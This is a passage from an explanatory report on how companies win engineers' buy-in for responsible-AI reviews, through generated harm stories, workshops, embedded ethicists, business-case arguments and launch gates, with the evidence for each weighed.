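A language model that gets a simple request for such stories tends to write bland ones about race and gender. Nahar and colleagues therefore built a program, running mostly on the model GPT-4o, that takes a description of the system and works in eight steps:

1. Start from a fixed list of harm types, such as unequal access to opportunities.
2. List the people the system affects, including unexpected ones. For a film recommender, these might be producers whose income depends on what it recommends.
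3. Give these people possible characteristics, such as an age or ethnicity.
4. Write a story for each combination of harm and affected person.
5. Show the model its own stories as examples of what to avoid, and ask for more surprising ones.
6. Sort the results into ten clusters of similar stories, and sample from the five smallest.
7. Revise each story to make it more concrete and severe, with a second model checking the result.
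8. Choose the two most severe stories.

For the bank's loan assistant, the program might produce a story like this invented one. A man asks the assistant about a payment holiday, mistakes its polite answer for approval and stops paying. His mother, who guaranteed the loan, finds out when another lender turns down her mortgage application. The engineers could easily have listed borrowers as stakeholders but forgotten guarantors, who never open the app.

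The researchers compared 120 sticky stories with 120 ordinary ones that the same model had written from a single prompt. A model acting as judge rated 78% of the sticky stories as surprising, against 35% of the ordinary ones. It rated fewer of the sticky stories as relevant, 89% against 98%, because some were too dramatic to relate to. One researcher also rated 30 stories by hand and mostly agreed with the judge model, except that it rated too many ordinary stories as severe.

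### What 29 practitioners did with the stories

Nahar and colleagues wanted to avoid attracting mainly people who already care about responsible AI, so they advertised a study of how people evaluate machine learning models and screened 291 replies to exclude people with a strong interest in responsible AI. They collected usable data from 29 practitioners, who each received a $35 gift card for about an hour's work.

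Each participant assessed a project of their own in a tool modelled on Microsoft's impact assessment. They did two tasks in random order. One asked how the system might distribute resources or opportunities unfairly, and the other asked how it might stereotype, demean or erase people. Everyone did their first task without stories. For the second, the researchers randomly gave each person either two ordinary stories or two sticky ones of about the same length.

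| Average per person | Ordinary stories: first task | Ordinary stories: second task | Sticky stories: first task | Sticky stories: second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent | 7.5 | 8.3 | 5.4 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm | – | 0.31 | – | 1.38 |
| New subcategories of harm | – | 0.54 | – | 1.88 |

People with sticky stories spent twice as long on the second task as people with ordinary ones. Comparing each group's increase makes the effect look larger, at 207% against 11%. But the sticky-story group had been quicker on the first task, before seeing any stories, which inflates its percentage. The difference was still large after the researchers adjusted for this. (The paper's introduction puts the gain in time at ten times, which doesn't match its own tables.)

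Judging from the averages, 13 people read ordinary stories and 16 read sticky ones. In the second task, the ordinary-story group added four new categories of harm in total, and the sticky-story group added 22. Six participants had listed no harms in the first task. Five of them then read sticky stories, and all five listed harms in the second task. The sixth read ordinary stories and again listed none.

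The researchers also asked participants to think aloud, and coded what they said. People with ordinary stories often skimmed them, and one asked whether they could just copy and paste a story as the answer. People with sticky stories more often connected them to past incidents or wider problems. Fifteen of the 17 participants who expressed surprise or enthusiasm had read sticky stories, but this is weak evidence of deeper thought because the program had picked those stories to be surprising. Only people with sticky stories questioned their own assumptions or considered the problem from several people's points of view, which is stronger evidence. However, the coders could probably tell from the comments which kind of story a person had read, which may have influenced their judgement.

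### Five attitudes and one change of mind

Nahar and colleagues sorted the participants into five profiles by attitude to RAI. Two of these profiles, the "learners" and the "indifferents", appeared earlier as examples of shallow awareness.

| Profile | People | Attitude at the start | Behaviour with the stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistors | 2 | Dismissed RAI as hype or irrelevant | Both read sticky stories and came to accept that they had overlooked some risks |
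| Indifferents | 6 | Called RAI important but did little about it | The four with sticky stories made concrete plans; the two with ordinary stories did the minimum |
| Followers | 7 | Did what their company required | The four with sticky stories went further than usual; the three with ordinary stories mostly listed obvious harms |
| Learners | 9 | Knew little about RAI | Those with sticky stories seemed to learn more |
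| Champions | 5 | Already promoted RAI by choice | Found similar harms with either kind of story |

One of the resistors, who worked on code generation, said of RAI, "I don't really believe in it, to be honest," and spent two minutes on the first task without listing a harm. They at first found the sticky stories possible in theory but very implausible. They then conceded that a model could fit English too closely and so work badly for code written by people who use other languages. By the end, they accepted that some problems they had considered mere tool issues counted as RAI. Two months later, they reported checking data for safety before training models on it, and adding safety and legal filters.

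Part of this change was about vocabulary, because the participant learned that a familiar kind of technical fault also belonged in a risk review. That could still be useful, since a developer who thinks of the fault as an ordinary bug might fix it but probably wouldn't ask anyone outside the team whom it hurts.

The profiles are less reliable than the averages. The lead researcher assigned them by reviewing the sessions afterward, so people's reactions to the stories may have affected their profiles. Neither resistor read ordinary stories, so nobody knows whether those would have worked as well on them.

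If the researchers had recruited only champions, they might have concluded that ordinary stories were just as good. Earlier tests of similar tools didn't account for participants' motivation, and Nahar and colleagues suspect that those tools work better for people who were already motivated.

### Limits of the experiment

Everyone did the task without stories first, so some of the rise between tasks could come from practice or from having warmed up to the subject. This weakens the evidence that stories are better than no stories. The comparison between sticky and ordinary stories is less affected, because both groups read their stories during the second task.

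Time is also a weak proxy for engagement. A person might spend longer because they are confused, or because a dramatic story is fun to discuss. Participants could ask for up to three extra stories, and one spent 31 minutes working through five. The number of new harm categories is a better measure, but it doesn't show whether the harms are likely, so a team could score well by listing many kinds of far-fetched harm.

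The evidence on lasting change is thin. The researchers contacted all 29 participants after two months, and nine replied. The six who had read sticky stories described changes such as recruiting more varied people for data collection and having experts check data quality, and one said their team had updated its terms and conditions. Of the three who had read ordinary stories, one had changed nothing, one vaguely intended to use AI more responsibly, and one had made plans but not acted on them. People who had made changes were probably more likely to reply, and nobody checked what the respondents reported.

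The experiment also included no lawyers, designers or other non-developers. It shows that developers can take an assessment form more seriously for half an hour, which is only part of buy-in. An engineer who has just missed an obvious harm might become more curious about what the debt adviser knows, but might equally conclude that the story program makes the adviser unnecessary.

Nahar and colleagues warn that people would grow numb to extreme stories if they saw them regularly. Dramatic examples could also draw attention away from slow harms, such as small fees a borrower pays every month. A language model writing the stories may repeat stereotypes about the people in them. The researchers recommend involving affected communities in choosing the stories. At the bank, the adviser could spend half an hour removing implausible stories, and the engineers would then first encounter the adviser's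 knowledge in a story about their own product.

Companies could also use games or automatic reminders, such as a programming add-on that prompts data scientists to complete the ethics part of a model's documentation. Nahar and colleagues cite research suggesting that games motivate people less as the novelty wears off. They hoped stories would lead to deeper change, but a one-hour session can't show that the effects of stories last longer.

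### Google's moral imagination workshops

The Google workshops take the idea of a tailored story much further. They were developed out of concern that company training addresses individuals, while teams make most design decisions. An engineer convinced by a course still has to persuade colleagues, and may lack the words or confidence to do so. Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2023), in *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination*, therefore proposed working with whole teams, preferably while their plans could still change.

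A workshop usually starts when a team lead, product manager or team member asks for one. The facilitators meet that person to learn about the project, then write a scenario about the team's technology five or ten years in the future. Over one or two days, participants take roles such as user or regulator, argue about the scenario in those roles, and discuss whose interests are at stake. Finally, they write "responsibility objectives", specific commitments that can go into the team's quarterly goals or product requirements.

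Between 2019 and 2025, Google staff ran more than 70 of these workshops for about 1,000 people. In a 2026 paper, Lange and colleagues analysed workshop notes, facilitators' debriefs, interviews and observations of ten sessions, and described 24 ways a workshop can fail. They attribute these failures to a lack of what they call epistemic trust, meaning engineers don't find the workshop, its facilitators or its content credible enough to take seriously.

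Relevance to the team's own project stood out in the interviews as the most important factor. The facilitators faced much the same trade-off as the designers of the sticky stories. A scenario set further in the future can reveal less obvious effects, but if it is set too far ahead, the engineers no longer recognise their technology in it.

Small technical mistakes could make participants disengage. In one workshop, the lead facilitator misdescribed the architecture of the team's system. Team members exchanged glances and several withdrew from the discussion. They rejoined after a second facilitator with a stronger technical background admitted the error and explained why the ethical point still applied to the actual system. At the bank, the debt adviser would do better to open with a case from the charity than with an explanation of language models. One of the engineers can give any technical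 explanation the session needs.

Rank mattered too. In another workshop, a senior manager spoke first and used the project's ethics to justify decisions the team had already made, while junior engineers stayed quiet. The facilitators had everyone write down their answers before speaking, and by the afternoon the juniors were challenging him.

When a team put the objectives into its goals or product requirements, later project discussions showed signs of continued attention to them. There was usually little sign of this after workshops that ended in general discussion. This is the closest thing to outcome evidence, but the facilitators followed up only where they could, and teams that already took the objectives seriously may have been more likely to put them in their plans.

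These observations are useful for running a session, but they don't show that the workshops make products safer. In 2023, Lange and colleagues said they were studying the method's effectiveness separately. Their 2026 paper still has no formal evaluation of outcomes and presents its advice as hypotheses from practice. Its authors worked at Google during the research, and the analysis relies heavily on the judgement of facilitators who want the programme to succeed.

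Only teams that wanted a workshop got one, so there is no information about teams that refused. Some reluctant individuals attended because a colleague had signed up their team. In a group working on core computing infrastructure, several people doubted that academic ethics was relevant to their work, and one said that "ethics is subjective". The facilitators stopped to explain that they hadn't come to judge anyone and that the team would be examining its own design choices. People who had been guarded then joined in more readily. So the workshops may reach some people who aren't champions, as long as somebody with influence over the team is already interested.

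Workshops also take far more time than stories. A one-day workshop would take 56 person-hours from the bank's seven-person development team, as much as the team would spend in all four joint review sessions.

### Ethicists who join the development team

A workshop ends after a day or two, whereas an ethicist who works with the team can be there when it makes a decision. People call this arrangement "embedded ethics", though *Reflections on Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (2023) notes that the term more often refers to teaching ethics to engineers. Training leaves engineers responsible for noticing a problem, while an embedded ethicist can notice it for them.

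McLennan and colleagues' *Embedded ethics* proposes that ethicists and technical staff working on medical AI talk regularly, formally or informally, throughout development, and try to anticipate and deal with ethical problems together. This makes a late review less likely and lets engineers get to know the ethicist before they have anything to disagree about.

*Embedded Ethics in Practice* (2024) reports on seven health projects that followed a 2019 pilot at the Technical University of Munich. One of them, DR-AI, aimed to develop diagnostic tools for dermatology and radiology. Its ethicists took part in strategic discussions and did research in the clinic, including on how their teammates saw the project's ethical issues. The paper describes its methods as successful, but this is the view of the people who used them, and a project with a built-in ethics group may attract developers who welcome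 one.

There is better evidence that some developers want this kind of help. *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers* (2026) describes focus groups in which people who develop medical AI suggested adding bioethicists to research teams. They said this in a discussion of ethics, so it may overstate how well they would receive an ethicist who asked them to delay a release.

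In Socio-Technical Integration Research, a related method, a social scientist or humanities scholar spends weeks or months in a laboratory and regularly asks researchers about their decisions. Lange and colleagues cite studies that documented changes in what the researchers considered and did. Those studies concern laboratories, where people may have more freedom to change direction than a product team with a launch date.

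Working closely with a team can also narrow what an ethicist asks. *Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care* (2025) describes 4D PICTURE, a project whose ethicists attend scientific meetings, give internal training and help with problems as they come up. The paper supports this role but warns that larger questions may get lost, such as the growing influence of big technology companies on health care. An embedded ethicist at the bank might help improve fifty answers about missed payments without ever asking whether people in serious debt should be talking to software. The debt adviser may find that question easier to raise because she doesn't depend on the team for daily company.

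### Champions and learning on the job

Full-time ethicists are expensive, so many companies rely on champions, who promote responsible AI among their colleagues because they believe in it or because they were appointed to do it. In early studies, most had taken on the role themselves. Eleven of the 26 people interviewed about their responsible AI work for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020) did that work outside their official job. Deng and colleagues find that studies since 2023 describe more formal roles, and Microsoft now uses "champion" as a title.

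Madaio, Kapania and colleagues (2024) found in *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job* that much of the learning still depends on individual effort. They interviewed 16 AI practitioners with some experience of responsible AI and 24 people who had developed training or other learning materials. Some practitioners had to take courses, but many described teaching themselves from company repositories, books, research papers and social media, and worried about whether they could trust what they found. One programme manager wanted "an authorized dealer of information" and reported relying largely on people they followed on Twitter.

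This kind of learning suits people who already know they have something to learn. A developer who believes a project carries no risk has no reason to look for material, and may not know what to search for. An interviewee said newcomers at one company might not realise that its resources were filed under "responsible AI", since colleagues had also used "fairness" and "human-centered ML".

Course content also matters. Madaio and colleagues found that learning materials tended to focus on calculations, toolkits and company procedures, while many learners and educators wanted more about how a system affects people in practice. An engineer who has learned only to compute a fairness metric and complete a form could reasonably think that a review requires nothing more. Such a course might make the engineer more confident and the debt adviser seem less necessary.

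Interviews with champions and educators can't show whether their colleagues changed. The best hint that they might comes from the Google workshops. When people found the role-play silly, others usually joined in once one participant committed to a part. Once one sceptic understood that the session wasn't an inspection, others often accepted that colleague's reasoning. These are observations and recollections, mostly from the facilitators, but they concern engineers who attended the workshops, not all of them by choice.

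If peers do have this effect, a company should choose champions for their standing among engineers as well as their enthusiasm. At the bank, the most respected engineer may be the one who fixes the assistant when it breaks at midnight. If that engineer asked the debt adviser one serious question, it could influence colleagues more than a month of optional lunchtime talks, since the people most likely to attend those already care.

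### A measured trial from software security

Security research offers a record of what happened after the training, which the AI studies lack. For *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues (2018) taught threat modelling at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city's computer systems. Threat modelling is a structured way of working out how a system might fail or be attacked, and what to do about it.

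The researchers taught a version from military strategy. A participant writes down an objective, lists the assets that support it, and finds the one that all the others depend on. The participant then works out what that asset needs to function, how each of those needs could fail, and who or what might cause the failure, and finally plans how to prevent it. Teams have to do something fairly similar in an AI impact assessment.

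Twenty-five employees volunteered in 2017 and took part during working hours for no extra pay. The instructor had spent four days watching people work there before teaching. Participants attended a one-hour class and practised on the Galactic Empire from *Star Wars*, then on an invented online shop. Each then spent an hour individually applying the method to their own job.

Thirty days later, 23 of the 25 agreed that threat modelling was useful in their daily work, and 20 said they had made it part of their routine. They had proposed 147 different defences, 64% of them new to the organisation. Employees began carrying out some of the plans within a week. Over 120 days, the new defences blocked 541 intrusion attempts, prevented the hijacking of five privileged accounts and led to repairs of three weaknesses in public-facing servers.

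The 30-day results are self-reported, but the later ones include log data, and Stevens and colleagues could link specific blocked attacks to plans that participants had made. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many of these defences the organisation would have adopted anyway. An outside consultant might also have spotted some of the weaknesses without a training programme.

The trial is weak evidence on how to win over reluctant engineers, because its participants already worked in security and the training was meant to help them do their jobs. A closer equivalent in AI would be training a company's own responsible AI staff. Attacks on a large city are also so frequent that a good defence soon produces visible results, whereas the bank's team could prevent a serious harm to borrowers and never find out.

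Still, AI companies could copy the follow-up. The bank could check after 30 days whether engineers had used the method without a reminder, and after 120 days which of their planned remedies were working in the assistant. It could also copy the second hour of training, because engineers who practise only on a fictional company may learn what is wrong with that company's product but not with their own.

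### Reaching people who are not already convinced

Who each kind of onboarding reaches depends largely on who chooses it. An engineer has to seek out a champion or a reading list, but a team lead can book a workshop for people who wouldn't have booked it themselves. An embedded ethicist meets everyone who attends the project's meetings, including people who don't want to meet one. A story included in an assessment could reach anyone who completes it.

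Stories have the strongest evidence with non-champions, because Nahar and colleagues deliberately recruited them. But the participants had agreed to give up an hour and were working in front of a researcher. The researchers' tool shows stories after users ask for help with brainstorming, which an engineer who wants to finish by five o'clock won't do. To reach this engineer, a company would have to show a story by default, near the start of the form, and keep it short.

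Embedded ethicists have a similar advantage in reach, but the evidence for them is much weaker. Unlike stories, they can also adapt if they notice over several months that an engineer has stopped listening. The two could be combined by telling a story at the first meeting and having an ethicist stay with the team afterwards, but nobody seems to have tested this.

A company that runs such a test should count everyone it hoped to reach, not only those who turned up. Suppose the bank invites 20 teams to a workshop. Five attend, and four of those then take the review seriously, so the organisers report a success rate of 80%. In another part of the bank, 20 similar teams find a story on the first page of their form, and six take the review seriously afterwards. Counting all 20 teams in each group, the success rate is 20% for the workshop and 30% for the story.

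## Appeals to shared value

An engineer at the bank who has been moved by a good story may still have a full week of other work, and will need a reason to choose the debt adviser's session over some of it. One option is a value proposition, an argument that the review serves goals its audience already has. Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021) advised a US government commission that agencies could win buy-in by showing that responsible AI is no barrier to their goals.

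Suppose the product manager wants the engineers to meet the adviser in January. There are several ways to ask:

- **Value proposition:** "She can show you which test conversations come from people in trouble, so your trigger will work better."
- **Moral appeal:** "These customers are in debt, and we owe them some care."
- **Threat:** "If you skip it, I'll bring it up in your appraisal."
- **Mandate:** "The assistant can't launch until you've met her."

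In a moral appeal, the speaker asks people to do what is right even if they gain nothing. In a threat, the speaker adds a penalty that they control, and a mandate takes away the choice. A product manager's warning that a regulator might fine the bank is a value proposition, even if it sounds like a threat, because the bank already wants to avoid fines and the product manager doesn't decide who gets one.

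### Six groups of motives

Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, give the fullest account of which arguments practitioners use. (This is not the Wang who led the Farsight study.) Between July and September 2023, they interviewed 16 people from 13 companies for 30 to 60 minutes each. Ten were scientists or engineers, two worked on products, and four were managers or executives. All had some insight into, or control over, how their company set its priorities for responsible AI.

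The researchers sorted the answers into six groups of motives. The table gives examples from each group and how many of the 16 people raised them.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| External cues | Fear of bad press (16), customers' wishes (13), public awareness of AI harms (10) |
| Regulatory pressure | Complying with the law (14) |
| Company success | Presenting RAI as useful to the business (14), standing out from companies that cut their RAI teams (7) |
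| Culture and individuals | People wanting to do good (9), a culture so ingrained that people called it "DNA" (4) |
| Effort and ease | Preference for steps that take little work (9), piggybacking on another change (5) |
| The company's wider situation | More resources in good economic times (5), existing enthusiasm for environmental work or privacy (4) |

Two of the paper's lists also include a "P0" who is missing from its table of participants and from both counts of 14.

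These numbers show how many people mentioned a motive, not how much it mattered. People may have mentioned bad press simply because it comes to mind easily. The interview guide also included a question about how participants would pitch fairness to their chief executive, which invites business arguments.

More seriously, the study looked for successes. Participants recalled what had worked, and nobody measured the effect of any argument. If a participant showed ten teams a list of scandals and five agreed to a review, those five might have agreed anyway, and the participant could easily forget the other five. Two of the three researchers also worked for a company in the RAI business, which benefits when other companies spend more on RAI. The interviews are best read as a list of arguments worth trying.

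### Tactics that practitioners remember working

Six participants found it useful to have a list of other companies' failures ready. One, at a large electronics company, called this "the most effective thing". A participant in finance said such cases show that things can go wrong even when people think they are in control. The bank's engineers would probably find it harder to dismiss a failed chatbot at another lender than a scandal about hiring software.

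Customer demand is a more immediate argument. A participant from a small hiring-technology company said the company would win no customers unless underserved communities trusted it. Deng and colleagues cite two studies in which work on explaining AI decisions gained support once coworkers saw that customers wanted it. They distinguish this from a general promise of long-term profit, since a customer who asks for a feature may pay for it this year.

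Other participants appealed to future savings. One spoke of "ethical debt", meaning work that a team skips now and has to make up for later, much as programmers later have to fix shortcuts in their code. Another borrowed the company's language, presenting RAI as a form of rigour and quality if the chief executive had used those words in writing to staff. A participant at an entertainment company found it easier to raise RAI after the company added user-centricity to its official values.

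Three participants recommended combining a number with a user's story. They often found the story easier to produce. Seven of the 16 participants wanted better ways to measure responsible AI (RAI).

A participant in manufacturing offered teams less compliance paperwork if they could show that they were dealing with responsible AI concerns. The same person admitted that "you can just kind of lean on people and annoy people with paperwork". The offer benefits teams that are about to be spared paperwork, but it is close to a threat for the others.

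This participant also had an argument for teams that wanted to collect as much data as possible, which was that a more transparent product would get people to talk more and so produce more data. But this supports a goal that a privacy reviewer might want to question, and someone who wins an engineer over by appealing to a goal will find it awkward to criticise that goal later.

### What to say to an engineer, a product manager and an executive

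One participant told Wang and colleagues that a data scientist and someone who manages model risk have very different needs. Another said that some coworkers who cared deeply about AI safety would listen to an argument about fairness if it concerned long-term benefit to people, but not compliance. At the bank, the same facts could support three different arguments.

An appeal to an engineer could read, "Your trigger misses six of the 30 customers the debt adviser marked as struggling. She can go through those six with you on Tuesday, which should take 45 minutes. I've filled in the form from your design notes, so you only have to correct it."

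Seven participants said people see RAI as grunt work, and Wang and colleagues also found that people dislike delays and paperwork. This pitch offers the engineer a technical puzzle, sets a definite end time, and removes most of the form.

One could tell a product manager, "The adviser needs two weeks, and I've put them in the plan. If she finds a problem in January, we change some replies, but if it's left for customers to find in April, we have to redo the handover while the call centre deals with complaints."

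Product managers have launch dates to protect, so an appeal to them should focus on timing. A participant at a social media company used a similar approach, which they called "time-boxes". Teams agreed to delay a launch by a fixed number of weeks and show that they were working on the problem, and they accepted this because they knew when the delay would end. But this work doesn't help customers if the problem remains when the delay ends, so the product manager should also agree on what would justify more time.

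An appeal to an executive might read, "In our trial of 200 conversations, the assistant failed to pass on six struggling customers. At 10,000 conversations a month, that rate would mean 300 people a month. One of the six had borrowed from her mother to make her last payment. We tell customers we'll help them early. The review costs $20,000. I can't prove it will save us more than that, but I think we should find out what happened to those six."

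This version combines a number, a story and the bank's own promise, and the speaker admits what they don't know. An executive who approves the review because of an invented saving may cancel the next one when the saving doesn't appear. One interview participant mentioned that some executives resist RAI because an earlier attempt hadn't been worthwhile.

Who makes the appeal also matters. Another participant said that even resistant people warmed up over time to a colleague who was thoughtful and pleasant to work with, including in small things like following up on emails.

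### Money or morals

Better evidence on how to pitch comes from research outside AI. Mayer, Ashford and colleagues (2019), in *The money or the morals?*, studied employees who tried to interest managers in social issues. *Fostering Social Change at Work Takes More Than Money*, an article from the University of Michigan's business school, describes a survey of 88 pairs of employees and managers. The employees reported how they had argued, and the managers rated how persuasive the employees were and how the organisation responded.

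Mayer and colleagues found that managers devoted more time and money to an issue when the employee used moral language and linked the issue to the organisation's mission. Moral language without that link was less effective, as was economic language. They found that the combination worked by making managers expect to feel guilty if they did nothing, not by inspiring them.

These employees chose their own arguments, so those who spoke about morals may have had more sympathetic managers. An experiment could rule this out, but two accounts of experimental results conflict. Michigan Ross reports that 170 adults, asked to imagine being supervisors, found an economic argument for green technology more persuasive than a moral one. Mayer and colleagues write in their abstract that their experiment supported using moral language, especially when linked to the organisation's values. The accounts may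 describe different experiments or different comparisons.

Neither the survey nor the experiment involved engineers deciding whether to give up an afternoon for a risk review. A company could find out fairly cheaply which appeal works on them. The bank, for example, could randomly assign teams to receive an invitation about avoiding rework or one about its promise to customers, then count how many engineers from each group come while the design can still be changed.

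### Do reviews prevent costly failures?

When practitioners use an economic argument, they usually rely on a business case like this:

1. Risk review prevents failures that would cost the company money.
2. The savings reach the people who pay for the review.
3. Somebody can show those savings in advance.

If all three premises are true, self-interest should be enough to get a review approved.

There is fairly good evidence that AI failures can be costly. Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, examined share prices around 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. The failures lowered the companies' value, especially at small firms and in more recent years. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports a much larger fall, averaging 21% in the short term compared with what market movements would predict.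 But it covers only five companies, so one disaster could account for most of that average.

Neither study tests whether a review would have prevented the failures. Some surveys by companies that sell AI services seem to provide this missing evidence. IBM Institute for Business Value's *The AI ethics trust engine* surveyed 915 executives and found that organisations spending more on AI ethics had higher operating profit and better returns on AI. In a survey by the consultancy EY, nearly every company had lost money through AI-related incidents, with an average loss of more than $4.4 million. Companies with oversight measures reported fewer risks and better returns.

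These are correlations, and the causation could easily run the other way, since a profitable company can afford an ethics team. Good management could also produce both the profits and the oversight. A 2025 survey that Fintech News covered is even weaker evidence, because it recorded opinions about returns rather than the returns themselves. Of the 254 senior technology executives surveyed, 56.8% named responsible AI standards as a leading contributor to more reliable returns. The first premise is plausible, but the evidence supports only the part about costly failures.

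### Who receives the savings?

The second premise is often false inside the company. In the incentive model, a review could save the firm money and still leave the team worse off. The bank's expected savings are therefore a better argument to make to an executive than to an engineer.

An appeal to shared value can also fail because the harm falls on people outside the company. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence. US-listed companies have to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers matched 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved, to see whether each company disclosed that type of risk before or after the incident. Language models did most of the sorting and agreed closely with a human on a sample.

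For half the incidents, the company did not disclose the type of risk either before or after. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. For example, filings by Alphabet, Google's parent company, covered the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die in November 2024. They did not cover the type of harm that occurred that same month, when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish media by 60–80%.

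Allmendinger and colleagues observed what companies disclosed rather than what the incidents cost, and some companies may have left out a risk that cost them money. But the pattern suggests that companies attend to harms that somebody can make them pay for. Song and colleagues found something similar in share prices, which fell most after accuracy failures and least after fairness failures.

This supports the common objection that the business case protects people only from harms that cost the company money. At the bank, a customer who gets a wrong answer about fees may complain and win compensation, but one who is too ashamed to write again won't complain. Reviewers whose work is justified by savings would have little reason to look for her.

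But the harms that companies count can change. Filings missed 85% of incidents in which AI demeaned or stereotyped groups of people before 2024, and have missed 3% since then. The change followed the release of ChatGPT and coincided with new rules in Europe and the US, and Allmendinger and colleagues can't separate these causes. An argument that failed with an executive in 2022 may be worth trying again.

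### Can anyone show the savings in advance?

The third premise is the weakest, because serious failures are rare. Suppose a review halves the chance of a serious harm, from 2% to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, a company would need this many projects in each group, one reviewed and one not:

7.84 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300

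(The figure 7.84 is a standard multiplier for these requirements.) Microsoft does just over 450 of its deeper reviews a year. It would need about five years of them for such a test, plus 2,300 similar projects that it deliberately left unreviewed, and the bank could never run a test like that.

Researchers have proposed ways to estimate the return without one. *The Return on Investment in AI Ethics* (Bevilacqua, Berente and colleagues, 2023) proposes counting direct financial returns, reputational effects, and capabilities that the company might use later. For example, what the bank's engineers learn from the debt adviser could help them build a better assistant for mortgage customers. *On the ROI of AI Ethics and Governance Investments* (Domin, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) similarly encourages companies to consider value created as well as losses avoided. These ideas are useful for thinking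 about benefits, but the framework doesn't measure any. According to IBM's *ROI in AI Ethics Framework Calculator v0.8.5*, which is based on the framework, the quantifiable returns are only part of the assessment.

Not all managers insist on numbers to justify investing in AI ethics and governance. Ganapini, Berente and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 managers for *Making Sense of AI Ethics and Governance Investments* and found two kinds of justification. Some managers spoke of compliance, risk and financial gain. People saw this approach as effective, but it could be short-sighted and seem insincere. Others spoke of doing the right thing but often had no clear plan for it. The paper recommends combining the two, which fits the survey findings on moral language, but it doesn't test the combination.

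Problems that a review has already found are much easier to show. The six missed customers are visible before launch, and the engineers can estimate how long a fix would take now and later. This gives a manager something specific to decide about, though it doesn't prove that the review is worth the time it takes.

### Publicity, downturns and the fear of finding something

A company that accepts RAI for the sake of its reputation may do only what improves its reputation. Deng and colleagues cite several studies in which companies adopted fairness tools mainly for public relations, or acted ethically only when it suited the business. A participant interviewed by Wang and colleagues said that companies compete to look responsible about advanced AI, but nobody can tell them they haven't done enough "because no one agrees on what's enough". Two participants still saw some use in empty gestures,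 since a public commitment can give employees an opening to ask for more, which seems plausible if somebody inside the company is ready to ask.

Profit arguments also lose force when profits fall. Three participants described hiring pauses or other effects of a weak economy, and one said that RAI work gets overlooked when people have more to do. A lender's customers may need a careful review most in these periods, since more of them will be missing payments.

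Fear of bad press can even stop a company from looking for problems. A participant at a social media company said the company was working on RAI but was too scared to talk about it or do anything visible, in case journalists criticised the attempt. Another participant worried about legal discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. Even a weak lawsuit could bring embarrassing material to light. The same person said companies were unsure whether RAI work could itself create risk.

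If the bank launches without a fix, a record of the six missed customers could look worse in court than no record. A bank lawyer who thinks only about this risk might prefer that nobody read the conversations. The same scandal that makes one executive want a review could make another want to avoid written evidence. Someone who uses scandals in a pitch should be ready to explain how the team will handle what it finds, and should involve the lawyer before the adviser starts reading.

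Practitioners know that their arguments involve compromise. The participant in manufacturing said, "We try not to be a gate. We try to be a steering wheel." This person didn't expect radical change, but thought small improvements were better than being ignored. That is a reasonable choice for someone with no power to stop a launch. If the engineers add a link to free debt advice because the product manager asked politely, some borrowers will get help they would otherwise have missed.

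The approach works less well when the right advice is to stop. If the debt adviser thinks the assistant shouldn't discuss repossession at all, better wording may not be enough, and the bank may have no financial reason to agree with her.

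## Mandates, launch gates and independent reviewers

The debt adviser would need some authority over the release to stop the loan assistant from discussing repossession if the bank wanted it to. Making her review compulsory might also seem to solve engineers' reluctance, since they would have to take part.

### Who can stop a release

Companies use the word "review" for arrangements that give reviewers very different amounts of power. A reviewer who only advises can recommend changes, but the product manager can ignore them. A launch gate bars a system's release until a review is complete, even if the review is unfavourable. For example, a reviewer might write that an AI assistant shouldn't discuss repossession, and the product manager could file her comment and launch the assistant on time. To prevent that, the reviewer would need a veto over the release. Under outside inspection, people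 who don't work for the company examine its systems and records and report what they find.

| Form of authority | What the reviewer can do | Who can overrule or limit the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommend changes | The product manager or the team |
| Launch gate | Hold up the release until the review is finished | Any executive who can grant an exception |
| Veto | Refuse the release | The chief executive or the board, unless a regulator holds the veto |
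| Outside inspection | Examine the work and report on it | The company, if it controls access and publication |

A gate or a veto can make engineers attend a meeting and answer questions, but it can't make them volunteer what they know. Suppose an engineer has noticed that the assistant sometimes applies the rules for car loans to unsecured loans. The form has no question about this, and the adviser wouldn't think to ask. The engineer will mention it if they want the review to work, but probably not if they only want a signature.

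A compulsory review therefore needs less buy-in when the reviewer can check more alone. A risk officer who can rerun a credit model on last year's loans needs little goodwill from the people who built it, while the debt adviser needs a lot. But compulsion might also create some buy-in, if people who would never have volunteered find the review useful.

### Stanford's condition on research grants

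The best-documented test of this idea comes from a university. Since 2020, Stanford researchers who want a grant from the university's AI institute have had to go through an Ethics and Society Review before they receive the money. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, described its first year. The review has five steps:

1. Researchers add a statement, often about a page long, to their grant application. They describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, then explain how they will reduce these risks in the design of the project.
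2. The institute judges the applications on merit and forwards the ones it wants to fund.
3. At least two members of a faculty panel read each proposal. One knows the broad field and the other brings a different perspective. They score their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments.
4. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and decides which researchers have to respond.
5. The panel's chairs work with those researchers until they have a reasonable plan. As a last resort, the panel can recommend against funding.

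The panel has included philosophers, historians and anthropologists as well as computer scientists. It can hold up funding and advise the institute, but the institute makes the final decision.

In the first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response from all six large projects and from ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every proposal. On 26 of the small projects, panellists raised a risk that the researchers hadn't mentioned.

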